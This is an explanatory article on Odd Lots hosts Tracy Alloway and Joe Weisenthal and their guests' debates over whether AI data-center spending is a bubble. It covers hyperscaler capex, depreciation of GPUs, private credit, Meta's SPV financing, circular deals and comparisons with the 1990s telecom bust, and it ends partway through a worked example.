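# Tracy Alloway and Odd Lots on Whether AI Investment Is a Bubble

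## Tracy Alloway, Odd Lots and the bubble question

Tracy Alloway is an American financial journalist who co-hosts *Odd Lots*, Bloomberg's podcast on finance, markets and economics, with Joe Weisenthal. She covered capital markets for the *Financial Times* from 2008 to 2015 and was deputy editor of its finance blog, FT Alphaville. She then moved to Bloomberg, where she co-hosted a television program and became an executive editor. Since early 2025, Alloway and Weisenthal have repeatedly discussed whether investment in data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) is a bubble.

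Weisenthal started a markets blog in 2004, joined Business Insider in 2008 and moved to Bloomberg in 2014. The podcast began a year later. He described its early days to Liz Hoffman, Semafor's business editor, in *Joe Weisenthal is not an AI doomer* (2026). Both hosts already covered the news in their jobs, so they used the show for subjects that would never fit a news cycle. He recalled that three early episodes were about the Florida real estate bubble of the 1920s. The pandemic led the hosts to cover more current events, and the show became known for long conversations about shipping, trucking and semiconductors.

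An Odd Lots episode is usually one interview of 45 minutes to an hour with someone who works in a trade or studies it. The hosts ask how the trade works, including who pays, who lends and what happens when a customer drops out. They also try out their own ideas on the guest. Most of Alloway's remarks about AI are ideas of this kind, and they are looser than a columnist's thesis.

### What the word "bubble" covers

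A bubble is a period when prices or investment run far ahead of what later earnings can support, so calling a current boom a bubble is a forecast. That forecast may be that shares are overpriced, that companies are building too much, or that the lending behind the construction is unsafe. Any one of these can be true without the others.

*Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell almost 13% in a day in late October 2026, even though revenue at its cloud division had more than doubled. The shares fell because total revenue and earnings missed forecasts and growth in the search business had slowed. Customers were buying the new computing capacity, but shareholders had paid a price that assumed even better results. How widely the losses from overpaying spread depends on market concentration, the share of a stock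 index's value or gains that comes from a few companies, because ordinary index funds invest heavily in the largest ones.

The question about construction concerns capital expenditure (capex), which is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. Most of it comes from the hyperscalers, the few companies that run computing at the largest scale, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. People often add Oracle. Much of the money buys GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models. Most of them come from Nvidia. AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop the leading models, use some of this computing capacity.

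Capex reduces a company's reported profit gradually, through depreciation, a yearly charge that spreads an asset's cost over its assumed useful life. Alphabet generally assumes a life of six years for servers and networking equipment, and seven to 40 years for data centers. A company that buys $6 billion of servers with a six-year life spends the cash up front but deducts only $1 billion a year from its reported profit. It has overbuilt if the servers wear out or become outdated before revenue from customers covers their cost. Even heavily used servers may not earn back their cost, because that also depends on unit economics, meaning what a company earns or loses on each additional sale. For example, a lab that loses money on every answer its model gives will lose more as it grows.

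Who bears the loss from overbuilding depends on how the building was financed. If a hyperscaler overbuilds out of its own profits, only its shareholders need lose money. Other builders depend on borrowing, including neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out GPUs. A company may also set up a special purpose vehicle, a separate legal entity that owns and borrows for one project and often keeps the debt off the company's balance sheet. The lender may be a bank, bond investors or a private credit fund, which makes loans with investors' money. In a circular deal, a supplier invests in or lends to a customer that then buys the supplier's products, so the supplier partly funds its own sales. S&P Global (2026), the parent of the credit-rating agency, observed in February that funding for data centers was shifting from equity toward debt, with private credit supplying much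 of it, and that this had raised some of the risks.

### The size of the spending

The four largest hyperscalers spent more than $251 billion on capex in 2024, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025), which Charles Fitzgerald compiles from company results. The next year's edition, Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), put their 2025 spending at $416.4 billion. In January, the companies' forecasts for 2026 totaled at least $640 billion. By the end of October, the forecasts totaled $720–740 billion, nearly three times the 2024 figure, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

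| Capex, $ billion | 2025 actual | 2026 forecast in January | 2026 forecast in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 134.7 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 91.5 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 72.2 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 118 | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 |

These totals are a rough guide to AI spending because they cover everything each company builds, including Amazon's warehouses, and leave out Oracle, the neoclouds and the labs. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter of 2026. The upward trend is clearer than the exact amount. Microsoft trimmed its forecast by $5 billion in October, but it blamed late deliveries of capacity from outside suppliers, and its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply. Amazon and Alphabet both expect to spend considerably more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks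 a combined total of a trillion dollars is likely.

Spending on this scale has reduced free cash flow, the cash a company has left after paying running costs and capex. The four companies' combined free cash flow was $62.4 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, down from $209.1 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Meta's shortfall was small, at $2.1 billion, based on figures in Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

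In April 2026, Jonathan Heathcote, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, explained on *Odd Lots* why falling free cash flow matters for share prices. He was discussing a paper he had written with Andrew Atkeson and Fabrizio Perri. American shares have looked expensive relative to earnings for years, but the three economists argue that they look much more reasonable relative to free cash flow, because companies have not needed to invest much and so had more cash left for their owners. Labor's share of income has also declined. If these changes are why valuations rose, a long period of heavy investment would remove part of the support for share prices. The hosts raised this possibility with Heathcote, and the October results are an early sign of it, at least among the companies building data centers. Whether the decline in free cash flow lasts depends on what the new data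 centers earn.

### Alloway's position

Alloway compared AI capital spending to Schrödinger's cat in the November 2025 episode with Paul Kedrosky, an investor who argued that borrowing had made the boom more dangerous. The cat, in a physicist's thought experiment, is both alive and dead until somebody opens the box. The spending could prove to be a moat, a lasting advantage that keeps rivals out, or a fatal weakness, and the two look much alike from the outside until the revenue comes in. A company with more computing power than its competitors is in a strong position if demand keeps growing and nobody can catch up. If demand disappoints, or if cheaper methods can do the same work, the company is stuck with the cost of its buildings and chips.

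A year later, the question is perhaps half answered, and the results can support either view. Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew 48% in the quarter that Chittum covered, which supports the moat argument. But Amazon's free cash flow over the year swung from a surplus of $14.8 billion to a deficit of $42.4 billion.

Her second remark was that AI could damage the wider economy, as housing did in 2007–08. In an ordinary recession, housing suffers because people lose their jobs, but that time, Alloway recalled, housing caused the trouble. At a live *Odd Lots* recording that June, the short-seller Jim Chanos, who profits when shares fall, had described one way AI could do the same. Fortune (2025) reported his warning that corporate customers might pull back on AI orders, which could shrink both company earnings and economic growth.

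The argument could apply even if shares are fairly priced and the data centers prove useful. Construction on this scale adds to growth while it lasts (S&P Global judged the contribution to the American economy material), so an abrupt stop would subtract from growth whatever the reason for it. The comparison with housing is weaker on who would be hurt. Millions of households owed the mortgages of 2007, and banks around the world held the losses. A hyperscaler that cancels a project it was paying for in cash does no comparable damage to lenders. Alloway's analogy therefore becomes more worrying as more of the construction is financed with debt. It has not been tested so far, because the spending has not stopped.

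She also warned that calling the AI race existential removes the limit on spending. An ordinary investment has to earn more than it costs, but executives who believe the loser of the race will become irrelevant can justify spending almost any sum to avoid losing. I think this is her sharpest point, because it explains how sensible managers could knowingly overbuild.

The record since then only partly supports this. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts in October 2026 that AI was "a once in a lifetime opportunity" and that spreading the cost over 25 years would be more convenient but was not possible. He conveyed urgency, but he also felt the need to add that Amazon could fund the plan. Amazon's shares fell roughly 7% after the results, so shareholders can still object, although their means of doing so vary. Meta plans to list a new class of non-voting stock in January 2027,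 partly to support future investment, which would leave control of the company unchanged.

Each of these remarks describes what could happen and how, but none amounts to calling AI a bubble outright. Stronger language in the text published with Alloway's interviews is easy to mistake for hers. Bloomberg's notes for the Kedrosky episode refer to "an unsustainable investment binge", but they are an unsigned summary of the conversation. In April 2026 she was the guest on Slate's *Why Everyone Is Freaking Out About Private Credit* (2026). When the interview ran in the *Odd Lots* feed, the accompanying blurb described private credit as "fueling the A.I. bubble", which is promotional copy and not a quotation from Alloway.

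### Weisenthal's doubts

Alloway worries about what the spending could do to the economy, while Weisenthal wonders whether the AI labs will ever make money. In May 2026, Hoffman told him that Anthropic was already as valuable as Amazon had been at 25 years old, and that this wealth had built up in private hands. Weisenthal replied that nobody knows "when or if any of these companies are going to get remotely profitable". Google, by contrast, is highly profitable. He said that one lab might win everything, or that people who are billionaires today might not be tomorrow.

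Weisenthal's doubt is about the labs' valuations. It leaves open whether the hyperscalers are building too much, since they could rent the same machines to other customers. His doubt doesn't come from a low opinion of the technology. He thinks enthusiasts overrate AI's skill with numbers and finance, but he attributes Anthropic's rapid growth in 2026 to its coding tool, Claude Code, and he is relaxed about AI's effect on white-collar jobs. He says he tries not to be too rigid in his expectations.

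### The main episodes

The hosts choose guests who can explain something, so their guests are not a representative sample of expert opinion. Weisenthal told Hoffman that most of his thinking at work is about who the next guest should be, and he spoke warmly of the years when social media let journalists find practitioners beyond the usual economists and bank analysts. Practitioners tend to have money at stake. Chanos gains when shares fall, and a chipmaker's chief executive gains when customers order chips. The balance of pessimistic and optimistic episodes is therefore a poor guide to what economists believe.

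Economists outside the show are also unsure. Krugman (2026), in *bubbel trubbel*, a conversation with Jared Bernstein and Jason Furman that November, called himself "surprisingly uncertain" whether AI is a bubble. Bernstein said it was "probably a bubble" and that AI was also likely to raise productivity significantly, perhaps even transform it.

The episodes that bear most directly on the question are these:

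- **June 2025:** Jim Chanos likened the leading AI companies to Cisco and Lucent, the network-equipment makers of the 1990s.
- **By mid-October 2025:** James van Geelen, founder of Citrini Research, discussed the financing of the largest projects and took what Bloomberg billed as the question everyone was asking, whether AI is in a bubble.
- **November 2025:** Paul Kedrosky worked through the arithmetic that would justify the spending.
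- **25 February 2026 (recording date):** Henry Blodget, a former Wall Street analyst, saw problems for OpenAI in its massive costs and stiff competition, by Bloomberg's summary.
- **11 April 2026:** Jonathan Heathcote explained high share valuations through free cash flow.
- **25 April 2026:** Chris Painter and Joel Becker of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, described how they measure the length of task a model can complete.
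- **27 April 2026:** John Sheehan and Craig Manchuck, fund managers at Osterweis Capital Management, discussed the growth of private credit and the prospect of more defaults.
- **21 May 2026:** Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the chipmaker Cerebras, talked about its very large chips in the week the company went public.
- **29 May 2026:** Gita Gopinath, a Harvard economist and former deputy head of the International Monetary Fund, counted the AI boom's need for capital among the causes of inflationary pressure around the world.

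## Comparisons with the dot-com and telecom busts

Guests who discuss an AI bubble on *Odd Lots* often begin with the late 1990s. Alloway pointed out that people tend to mix up two bubbles from those years, one in internet companies such as the retailer Pets.com and the other in the networks that carried internet traffic. The networks are the closer match for AI data centers, because building them took enormous spending on physical assets, much of it with borrowed money.

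### How the telecom boom began and ended

Blair Levin was chief of staff at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecom regulator, in the 1990s and later worked on Wall Street. He described the 1990s telecom boom in Odd Lots' *The Last Time Investors Really Got Excited For Tech Infrastructure* (2025). Netscape, an early web browser, showed investors and politicians what the internet could become, much as ChatGPT did for AI in late 2022. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 then opened the market. Until then, phone networks carried voice, cable networks carried video, and regulation protected each of them. Once every network carried digital data, they could all sell the same services. Local phone companies, long-distance carriers and cable operators all wanted to enter one another's businesses.

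Little-noticed FCC rules made it cheaper for new phone companies to enter the market. They required established phone companies to charge other networks only the real cost of completing a call, which Levin put at zero, and let customers keep their number when they changed wireless provider. New firms called competitive local exchange carriers began building local networks. One Wall Street analyst described them to Levin as construction companies for the long-distance carriers, since AT&T was expected to buy what they built. AT&T's chief executive tried to merge with a local phone company instead. The FCC resisted, but a merger eventually went through, and Levin said this was more or less the end for the new carriers. A neocloud that depends on one or two large customers takes a similar risk, because those customers can build for themselves.

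Investors also relied on a bad forecast. MCI, a long-distance carrier, and others said that digital traffic was doubling every quarter, when it was doubling every year. Over two years, traffic grows 256-fold at the faster rate but only fourfold at the slower one, so a company that built for the faster rate would have had 64 times the capacity it needed. Demand for the internet was growing very fast, but companies still built too much. Rapid growth in AI use likewise does not protect companies that have built for even faster growth.

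Debt made the mistake more expensive. Levin said a network may be designed to last 30 or 50 years, but its owner must not run out of money before the revenue arrives. Alloway recalled from her years as a capital markets correspondent that veteran bond investors count the 2001 telecom crash and the 2008 financial crisis among the big moments of their careers.

Weisenthal asked for the first "cool breeze", the earliest hint that the boom was ending. Levin chose the day after Time Warner agreed to merge with AOL, the dial-up internet provider, in January 2000. Broadband was about to make AOL's main business obsolete, so the price made no sense to people who knew the industry. Internet applications began to fail afterward, and many of the data networks failed about a year later.

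Levin mentioned a false alarm about AI. In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a model that appeared to need far less computing power, and Nvidia's shares plunged, but the large companies kept their investment plans and have since expanded them a great deal. Big mergers have also returned. Companies are scrambling to compete with AI in a record year for large deals, according to the notes to a September 2026 episode of Odd Lots with the Goldman Sachs banker Gene Sykes. But a high volume of deals is much weaker evidence than Levin's warning sign, which was one deal that insiders could see was foolish.

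### Investors' money as revenue

Henry Blodget covered internet stocks for Merrill Lynch in the 1990s, was barred from the industry after the crash, and later founded Business Insider, where he was Weisenthal's boss. He said in Odd Lots' *Henry Blodget on AI, Dot-Coms, and What's Changed In 25 Years* (2025) that the large listed technology companies were "categorically not" in a bubble. Nvidia traded at 30 to 35 times its yearly earnings, which he considered high but arguably reasonable. He made an exception for Tesla because he thought its price had almost nothing to do with its current business.

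Blodget saw the likeness to the 1990s in private companies. OpenAI had just raised money at a valuation of $300 billion, 25 times the roughly $12 billion in revenue expected that year. Blodget explained how professional investors could accept this. An earlier financing model had apparently projected revenue of $100 billion in 2029, and $300 billion is only three times that. The investors also held preferred stock, which is repaid before ordinary shares if a company is sold or wound up. By Blodget's reckoning, they would lose money only if OpenAI fetched less than $40 billion. However, preferred shares usually convert into ordinary ones when a company goes public, and their owners then lose that protection.

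Blodget warned against buying a cheaper rival because the leader is expensive. Investors who had missed Amazon and Yahoo bought Lycos and Excite, and nearly all such companies became worthless. He said AI might have room for more than one winner, and so far it has. Anthropic, which he named as one of the secondary labs, has since grown enormously in value.

His most useful contribution was explaining why Yahoo's results had looked so healthy. He knew by 1998 that internet shares were in a bubble, and he searched for the debt he assumed was behind it, but he missed the real source, the stock market. He recalled that around 400 companies went public in 1999. A typical one raised $30 million, then quickly spent $5 million on a promotional deal with Yahoo, $5 million on servers from Sun Microsystems and $5 million on Oracle's products. Investors' money became Yahoo's revenue, which justified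 its share price. When investors stopped buying new shares, the start-ups stopped spending, and Yahoo's stock fell by about 93%.

The same thing could happen without any borrowing if AI start-ups spend investors' money on computing. Alloway also worried that hedge funds were lending to CoreWeave against its GPUs while Nvidia was an investor in the company. She called the arrangement circular and said that private deals made it very hard to track. Blodget agreed, and said that if demand for chips collapsed, Nvidia might turn out to be trading at 200 times the next year's earnings. For a share priced at 35 times earnings, that would mean profit falling by more than 80%.

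Blodget guessed that AI might be at the equivalent of 1997 in the dot-com boom. He recalled that internet shares fell 20–30% almost every year of that boom. Each time, commentators said the madness was over, and the shares then reached new highs. A sharp fall in AI shares, like the one in autumn 2026, is therefore poor evidence that the AI boom has ended.

### Chanos's argument about profits

Jim Chanos also worried about an abrupt drop in demand. He appeared on the Odd Lots episode *Jim Chanos on Who's Getting Caught Swimming Naked* in April 2025. According to a related Bloomberg headline, he thought the biggest risk for markets was another event like DeepSeek's release. That risk has not materialized. Cheaper methods have kept arriving, but the largest companies have kept raising their spending on chips and data centers.

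At the live recording in June 2025, he made a more general argument about accounting. A chipmaker counts the full price of a chip as revenue at the time of sale, but the buyer depreciates the chip over several years. While orders are rising, the corporate sector as a whole therefore reports the gains from construction sooner than the costs.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A seller keeps half the price of each server as profit, and the buyer spreads the cost over six years. Orders double twice and then stop. The table leaves out whatever the buyer earns from the servers.

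| $ billion | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 6 | 12 | 24 | 0 |
| Seller's profit | 3 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| Buyer's depreciation | 1 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Effect on combined profit | +2 | +3 | +5 | −7 |

In the fourth year, combined profit is $12 billion lower than in the third, although nobody has defaulted and every server still works. A delay would have a similar but milder effect. In *Chanos warns of AI pullback, ‘absurd’ Bitcoin treasury companies* (Ogunrinde, 2025), Chanos said that projects can go on hold for six or nine months, which immediately hurts the seller's revenue. Cisco and Lucent had enormous backlogs of orders in 2000 that suddenly disappeared.

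Chanos compared sales with gross domestic product (GDP) to show that AI had become large enough to matter. Nvidia's revenue was running at about $140 billion a year, while US GDP was $29 trillion. Cisco and Lucent together had sold about $50 billion when GDP was $10 trillion. Both ratios are roughly 0.5%.

In November 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, according to Xinhua, or about $463 billion at an annual rate. If US GDP is between $31 trillion and $33 trillion, Nvidia's revenue is now equal to 1.4–1.5% of GDP, about three times the ratio Chanos calculated for either period. If Nvidia's sales halved, the loss would be larger relative to the economy than if Cisco and Lucent had lost all of theirs.

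The ratio is only a rough measure of scale, because it compares Nvidia's worldwide sales with the output of one country. GDP also counts only the value added within that country, and other companies make most of Nvidia's chips in Asia. If American firms bought fewer of these chips, imports would fall along with investment, which would partly offset the effect on GDP but not the loss to Nvidia's profit.

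The 2001 recession followed this pattern, hurting profits much more than output. Bureau of Economic Analysis figures show that the US economy grew by about 1% in 2001, although it shrank in two quarters. The reported earnings of S&P 500 companies fell by roughly half. Much of that fall came from companies writing down assets they had overpaid for, and the government's measure of profits, which excludes such write-downs, fell far less. Chanos's warning is therefore more convincing for earnings, and so for share prices, than for the wider economy. In June 2025 he said the pullback had not yet come, and it still has not. Anyone who acted on the warning then would have missed a tripling of Nvidia's sales.

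### Willer's rule for buying a bubble

Dirk Willer, head of macro strategy at Citigroup, tried to solve the timing problem with a rule based purely on price. He defines a market as being in a bubble when it rises more than two standard deviations above its long-term trend, after inflation. (A standard deviation measures how far prices usually stray from the trend.) In Citi's *The Bubble Playbook* (2025), he explained that he prefers price to valuation, which compares price with earnings, because earnings can be in a bubble too. A valuation may therefore look reasonable only because profits are temporarily high. Chanos's argument describes one way this could happen.

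By this definition, the US stock market has been in a bubble nine times since 1929. It entered the latest one in June 2025, or in May according to the Odd Lots episode notes. Willer advises buying when the market enters a bubble, because it kept rising in eight of the nine cases and fell straight away only in 1929. But the length of the rise varies a great deal, and the market usually loses most of the gains when the bubble ends.

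An investor who follows this advice needs a signal to sell. Willer described one in Odd Lots' *Citi's Dirk Willer on How You Know When the Bubble Is Over* (2025). A few large companies tend to lead the market in a bubble, so he watches the seven biggest and treats it as a sell signal if three of them fall below their average price over the previous 200 days. Citigroup also keeps a score of investor complacency, based partly on investors' positions, optimism and borrowing, and considers a reading above 17 a warning. In the bank's historical test, leaving the market at such readings cut an investor's worst loss by about a third.

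Neither signal had appeared when Willer and his colleague Adam Pickett recorded the *Playbook* in October 2025. The dot-com boom gave Willer another reason to think the end was some way off. Equipment spending in that boom peaked only a little more than six months after share prices did, so anyone who thought shares had peaked in October 2025 had to believe that AI construction would peak by about the middle of 2026. Construction didn't peak by then, and the hyperscalers kept raising their forecasts for the year.

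The advice to buy has produced a modest gain. According to the notes to the 1 October 2026 episode of Odd Lots, the main indices were surging while many individual stocks did badly. The autumn sell-off then erased most of the gains made since Willer's appearance. The Nasdaq Composite rose from roughly 22,900 when he appeared to about 24,200 in early December 2026, a return not much better than that on cash. People who bought in June 2025 did better. Willer had also expected low interest rates to prolong the bubble, but by October 2026 the Federal Reserve was raising them. This makes the market more like the earlier bubbles he described, because the Fed usually raised rates while they were growing.

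Nine cases are very few to build a rule on. Pickett said the exit signal had given an early warning in 2025, as well as in the dot-com bust and in 2022. But the market was back in bubble territory by June 2025, so an investor who sold that spring had to buy back within months or miss the rise. The rule also cannot show whether AI will earn enough to justify its cost, because it uses no information about AI.

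### Who profits in the end

Jerry Neumann, a retired venture capitalist, compares AI to an earlier technology, the shipping container, in his 2025 essay *AI Will Not Make You Rich*. In a passage quoted by Meriwether-Hocker (2025), in *Jerry Neumann*, he writes that the container revolution "made only a single founder temporarily rich". That founder had started Sea-Land, the line that introduced containers, and made money mainly by selling early. In Odd Lots' *Jerry Neumann on the Problem With Investing in AI Right Now* (2025), Neumann explained that established lines such as Maersk adopted containers because they could not risk being left behind. Once everyone had them, shipping became cheap, and the benefit went to customers. Walmart and IKEA gained the most, because they used cheap transport to sell a far wider range of goods in far larger volumes.

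Neumann draws on Carlota Perez, an economist who argues that each technological revolution goes through an investment frenzy and a crash before society puts it to full use. He places AI at the end of the computer revolution, as shipping containers came at the end of the age of mass production. He argues that established companies with a lot of knowledge work stand to gain most at that stage, provided they use AI to do more business and not merely to cut costs. He also expects overcapacity in chips and data centers.

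Levin reached a similar conclusion from the telecom bust. Google and Facebook bought networks cheaply years after the crash and made a lot of money with them. He said property developers know that the third owner often makes the profit. But he also expected the big cloud companies to win "no matter what", and they are among the main builders this time.

The container analogy doesn't fit Nvidia well, because Nvidia has already made a fortune supplying the builders. Shipping lines offered much the same service and had to compete on price, whereas Nvidia has had few serious rivals for its best chips. Neumann's argument applies better to AI labs and computing providers, if customers come to see their products as interchangeable. Even then, it would show only that the builders were poor investments, not that there would be a crash.

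### Where the comparison breaks down

The telecom builders borrowed heavily before they had the revenue to repay the debt. The hyperscalers entered the AI boom with large, profitable businesses, and Neumann thought this made a painful collapse unlikely, because a billion-dollar loss by Microsoft on a data center would barely affect the economy. Citi's *AI* (2025), written by Willer's own colleagues, similarly argued that there was no bubble yet because the leading companies were paying for growth out of free cash flow. This argument was strong in October 2025 but has weakened since, as free cash flow has shrunk and more of the construction relies on debt.

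AI computing capacity is also used much more heavily than telecom fiber was. Telecom companies laid far more fiber than anyone needed, and much of it sat unused for years, while Microsoft was still short of computing capacity in October 2026. This is probably the best evidence against the comparison, but it shows only current demand. Cisco and Lucent had more orders than they could fill until shortly before the crash, and Yahoo had plenty of advertisers. Whether the comparison holds depends on how many of today's customers could keep paying if investors stopped funding them.

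The third difference is that chips become obsolete faster than fiber, which makes AI look worse. Fiber laid in 1999 was still useful when Google and Facebook bought it, and better equipment at each end let the same cable carry more traffic. Alphabet assumes that a server lasts six years, and some critics think GPUs lose their value sooner. Levin said that data centers would "have value forever", which is plausible for the buildings and their power connections, but not for the chips inside. If the boom ended in a glut, a buyer who waited five years for a bargain, as the buyers of fiber did, would get a building full of obsolete machines. But the glut would probably be shorter than the one in fiber, because surviving companies would have to replace their old chips.

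## What the debt, the accounts and the circular deals show

The short life of AI chips matters most to anyone who has lent money against them. Lending was central to Paul Kedrosky's case on *Odd Lots* in November 2025. He argued that AI combines four things that have fed earlier bubbles: real estate, an exciting technology, loose credit and the hope of a government promise to cover losses if projects fail.

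A data center is both a property investment and a technology project. A developer buys land, builds on it and borrows against the rent. The technology gives everyone a reason to expect more tenants, and private credit funds have plenty to lend. American politicians also describe AI as a race with China, so lenders may think the government would rescue the largest projects. Early that November, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had suggested a federal backstop for chip financing, then quickly withdrew the idea.

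The combination is risky because each part can ease doubts about another. A lender who cannot judge the technology can rely on the land and the lease, and one who doubts the lease can hope for a rescue. The argument is weakest on the backstop, since nobody had promised one. It is stronger on property and credit, and Meta's largest data center is a good example of both.

### How Meta borrowed through a separate company

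Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia University, explained the deal in Markus' Academy's *Stijin Van Nieuwerburgh on AI Data Centers* (2026). Meta originally owned the whole project, a campus in Louisiana with two gigawatts of power capacity. It then sold 80% to the investment firm Blue Owl for $2.5 billion. Their joint venture, an SPV, borrowed $27.3 billion by selling bonds, so lenders supplied about 90% of the money.

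Meta pays rent to the SPV, which uses it to pay the bondholders. Meta signed five four-year leases instead of one 20-year lease, and it can decline to renew them. If it leaves, it must guarantee the SPV a minimum value for the property. Meta will certainly face one obligation or the other, but accounting rules don't require it to record either the future leases or the guarantee as a liability.

Van Nieuwerburgh estimated that Meta could have borrowed in its own name at a rate 1.2 percentage points lower. On $27.3 billion, that would have saved about $330 million in the first year. He thinks hyperscalers accept the extra cost because they want investors to keep valuing them like software companies, which own few physical assets and owe little. The bonds looked safe in March 2026, when they traded above face value. The danger is greater for Meta's shareholders, who may underestimate what the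 company owes.

*Odd Lots* returned to such contracts in December 2025, with one episode on data center financing and another on Dan Wertman, whose company Noetica analyzes debt deal documents. Terms like Meta's guarantee determine who pays if a tenant leaves, and the size of the debt alone doesn't show what those terms are.

### Safe tenants and profitable tenants

Van Nieuwerburgh compares a data center lease to a corporate bond, because its value depends on whether the tenant can keep paying. A hyperscaler almost certainly can, so it pays a low rent. Kedrosky explains that an owner can raise the building's yield (its income relative to its cost) by mixing in weaker tenants that pay more.

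Suppose a building costs $1 billion and the owner borrows $700 million at 7%, so interest is $49 million a year. Renting the whole building to a hyperscaler brings in $70 million a year after running costs. If the hyperscaler takes only half and a neocloud rents the other half at twice the rate, income rises to $105 million. But if the neocloud fails and its half stands empty, the owner is left with the hyperscaler's $35 million, which is too little to pay the interest.

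Hyperscalers absorb some of this risk. Van Nieuwerburgh said that labs such as OpenAI are start-ups, so they usually buy computing from a hyperscaler instead of leasing a building. The landlord then has the hyperscaler as a financially strong tenant, and the hyperscaler takes the first loss if the lab cannot pay. Bonds backed by data center buildings offer little other protection, since many depend on a single borrower with a single tenant.

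### Long loans and short-lived chips

Kedrosky's other objection was that some loans last far longer than the chips they help pay for. A borrower that hasn't earned enough to repay a loan when it comes due has to find a new one, and he expects a wave of such refinancing in 2028. Chips installed in 2025 will then be three years old, with half their lives left if a GPU lasts six years, but worthless as security for the new loan if it lasts only two.

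This mismatch affects less of the debt than Kedrosky's argument suggests. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, computing equipment accounts for about half of the investment, but hyperscalers pay for most of theirs without borrowing. Most of the debt finances buildings, which last much longer. Much more efficient chips or a shift of AI work to phones could make the buildings less valuable too.

The problem is more serious for neoclouds that borrow against the GPUs themselves. *Bubble or Nothing*, a paper from the think tank Center for Public Enterprise, also identifies debt as the sector's weakness. PREA, an association for pension funds that invest in real estate, published a discussion of the paper that singled out GPU-backed loans and debts that do not match revenue. The discussion also stressed that chipmakers, tenants, data centers and lenders depend on one another through contracts, so a failure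 at one can hurt the rest.

### How long a GPU lasts

Kedrosky said that a heavily used GPU lasts only 18 months to two years. If he is right, companies that depreciate chips over six years are reporting far too much profit. Suppose a company buys $12 billion of chips and earns $5 billion a year from them after running costs. It would report a profit of $3 billion a year if it spread the cost of the chips evenly over six years, but a loss of $1 billion a year if it spread the cost over two.

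| Life of the chips | Yearly depreciation | Yearly profit or loss | Total earned before depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six years | $2 billion | $3 billion profit | $30 billion |
| Two years | $6 billion | $1 billion loss | $10 billion |

If the company assumes the chips will last six years but they last two, it reports $6 billion of profit over those two years. It then has to write off the remaining $8 billion of their value, leaving a $2 billion loss on the whole investment.

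Most of the big companies lengthened their depreciation schedules as the boom approached. According to DSHR's Blog (2025), Microsoft went from four years to six in 2022, Alphabet did the same in 2023, Amazon and Oracle went from five to six in 2024, and Meta went from five to five and a half in January 2025. Amazon later moved some equipment back to five years, which cost it $700 million, or about 1% of its 2025 operating profit. In July 2025, Chanos wrote that most of Meta's profits would be materially overstated if its AI chips lasted only two to three years. Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before 2008, later accused the big technology companies of hiding $176 billion of depreciation in this way.

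The evidence from 2026 is against them. Duprey (2026), in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*, reported that rental prices for older chips undercut Burry's argument. Val Zlatev, a partner at the technology hedge fund Analog Century Capital, had made a similar point in a debate with Chanos that June. He said that the price of computing on the spot market, where customers rent at short notice, had risen 40–50% since January, according to Huxiu (2026), a Chinese business site. Rents on older GPUs were rising too. According to another Chinese site, iFeng (2026), Zlatev said a GPU's economic life was perhaps six years and definitely not two.

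Failure rates also make a two-year life look too short. Meta reported in its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models that faulty GPUs or their memory interrupted training 220 times during 54 days on 16,384 GPUs. Even if every fault had destroyed a different chip, that rate would mean losing about 9% of the chips a year, and more than four-fifths would still be working after two years.

But a working chip can still not be worth running if a newer one does the same job with much less electricity. High rents in 2026 partly reflect a shortage of new chips, and old ones could lose value quickly if the shortage ended. That would hurt owners less if they had already recovered their costs. Nebius, a neocloud, expected the contracts it signed in the second quarter of 2026 to pay back their cost in about 22 months, compared with two to three years previously. Kedrosky's estimate therefore describes chips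 in 2026 poorly, but companies cannot yet know whether the chips they are buying now will earn good rents for six years.

### Private credit as shadow banking

In her April 2026 Slate interview, Alloway described private credit as shadow banking under a new name. Shadow banking is lending by firms that aren't banks and so don't have the same rules or protections. The term got a bad reputation in the 2007–08 crisis, when such lenders held large amounts of mortgage debt that few outsiders understood.

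Her comparison is a good one on secrecy. Van Nieuwerburgh said little is known about who would bear the losses on data centers. If the debt ends up with pension funds and insurers, ordinary households are exposed, while losses at private credit funds would fall more on wealthy ones. The amounts are also large. He cited a Morgan Stanley forecast of $1.15 trillion in private loans, bonds and securitizations (bonds backed by a pool of assets or loans) over four years. Securities backed by subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with weak credit) totaled about $2 trillion in 2007.

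The comparison is weaker on how a crisis would spread. Many shadow banks in 2007 relied on loans they had to renew every day or every few weeks, so they could run out of cash almost at once. Private credit funds usually lock up investors' money for much longer. Bad data center loans could still cost those investors a lot, but the losses would probably emerge over months or years.

### How a circular deal works

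A simplified example shows why circular deals, such as the one Alloway saw between Nvidia and CoreWeave, make accounts harder to read. A chipmaker buys $10 billion of shares in an AI lab. The lab pays the $10 billion to a cloud provider for a year of computing, and the cloud provider uses it to buy chips that cost the chipmaker $5 billion to make. The table leaves out every other cost and spreads the price of the chips over six years.

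| $ billion | Cash received | Cash paid | First-year result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | 10 for chips | 10 for shares, 5 to make chips | 5 profit |
| AI lab | 10 for shares | 10 for computing | 10 loss |
| Cloud provider | 10 for computing | 10 for chips | 8.3 profit |

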